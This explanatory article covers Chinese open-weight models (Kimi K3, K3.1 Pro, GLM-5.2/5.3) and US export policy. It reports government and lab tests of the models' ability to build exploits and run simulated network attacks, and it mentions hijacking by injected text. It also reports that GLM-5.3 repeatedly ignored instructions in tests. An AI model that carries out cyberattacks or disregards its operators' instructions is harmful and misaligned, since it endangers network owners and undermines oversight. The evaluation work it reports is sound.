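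In return, the company gets a model that changes only when it chooses, so it can test one version for months without worrying that a provider will alter or retire it. Safety institutes can also inspect the internal workings of open-weight models, which outside testers rarely get to do with American models. India's institute, for example, could inspect K3.1 Pro without asking Moonshot or the White House. It would still lack the training data, and the House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

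### What the government tests found

CAISI has published several assessments of Chinese models. It is part of the Commerce Department, which also restricts chip exports and issued the June order. The US government wants other countries to buy American AI, and CAISI's choice of models and questions may reflect the government's interests. However, one of the most detailed assessments was a joint project with Britain's AISI.

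In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks. In each, the model is given a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and must build an attack. The second test was AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average for ExploitBench.

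| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose on the target | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given initial access, but they called the results preliminary. The simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalize setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

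The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary Claude customer could not get the level of help these scores suggest. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on. An attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

Other results for Chinese models were mixed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider uses text to trick a model into working for them. Resistance to hijacking matters to the Bengaluru firm because its software reads messages from strangers all day.

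In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also be a problem for ordinary business use.

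### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This protection should last longer than teaching the model to refuse, because users would have to teach it the missing material instead of just removing its refusals to get at what it already knows.

According to Constantin, Moonshot compared two versions of the model on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still did far better than Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%, and not much worse than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7%.

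The small effect is not very surprising, because finding and exploiting a flaw depend heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. Removing much more hacking ability would probably make the model worse at ordinary coding. The July results for Kimi K3 are a poor guide to its successor, K3.1 Pro, which solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's test.

### Did the June order drive users to Chinese models?

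Critics of American restrictions often warn that the restrictions will push customers towards China. This is plausible, but public adoption data do not yet show such a shift after June 2026.

Chinese models were already spreading before the order. The House committees opened their investigation in April because American companies were adopting the models, and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that companies chose the models mainly for their cost, the freedom to customise them and their near-frontier performance. Fear of losing access was not among the main reasons, but American companies have less reason than foreign ones to fear an order aimed at foreigners, so companies in India or France might have different motives.

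There is little evidence about how use changed after June. Many companies run downloaded copies on their own computers, where nobody counts the tokens, and the House committees found much of this use hard to track.

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because GLM-5.2 came out four days after the cut-off and Kimi K3 a month later. Customers might have switched because of the cut-off or because the Chinese models had improved. Either reason could also explain Sarvam's decision to offer Chinese models in India.

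A hosting company with detailed records could estimate the effect better by comparing customers who had used Fable 5 with those who had not during the four days between the order and the release of GLM-5.2. The effect might well be small, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Opus 4.8 still worked.

Price also makes it hard to tell whether customers choose open models because they worry about access. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one index, at 60% of the price, so many customers had a reason to switch regardless of US policy. But K3.1 Pro's API costs the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison, so customers who pick it over Sol are not doing so for a lower list price. If foreign customers chose K3.1 Pro over Sol more often than similar American customers did, that would be better evidence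 of worry about access than a rise in total use.
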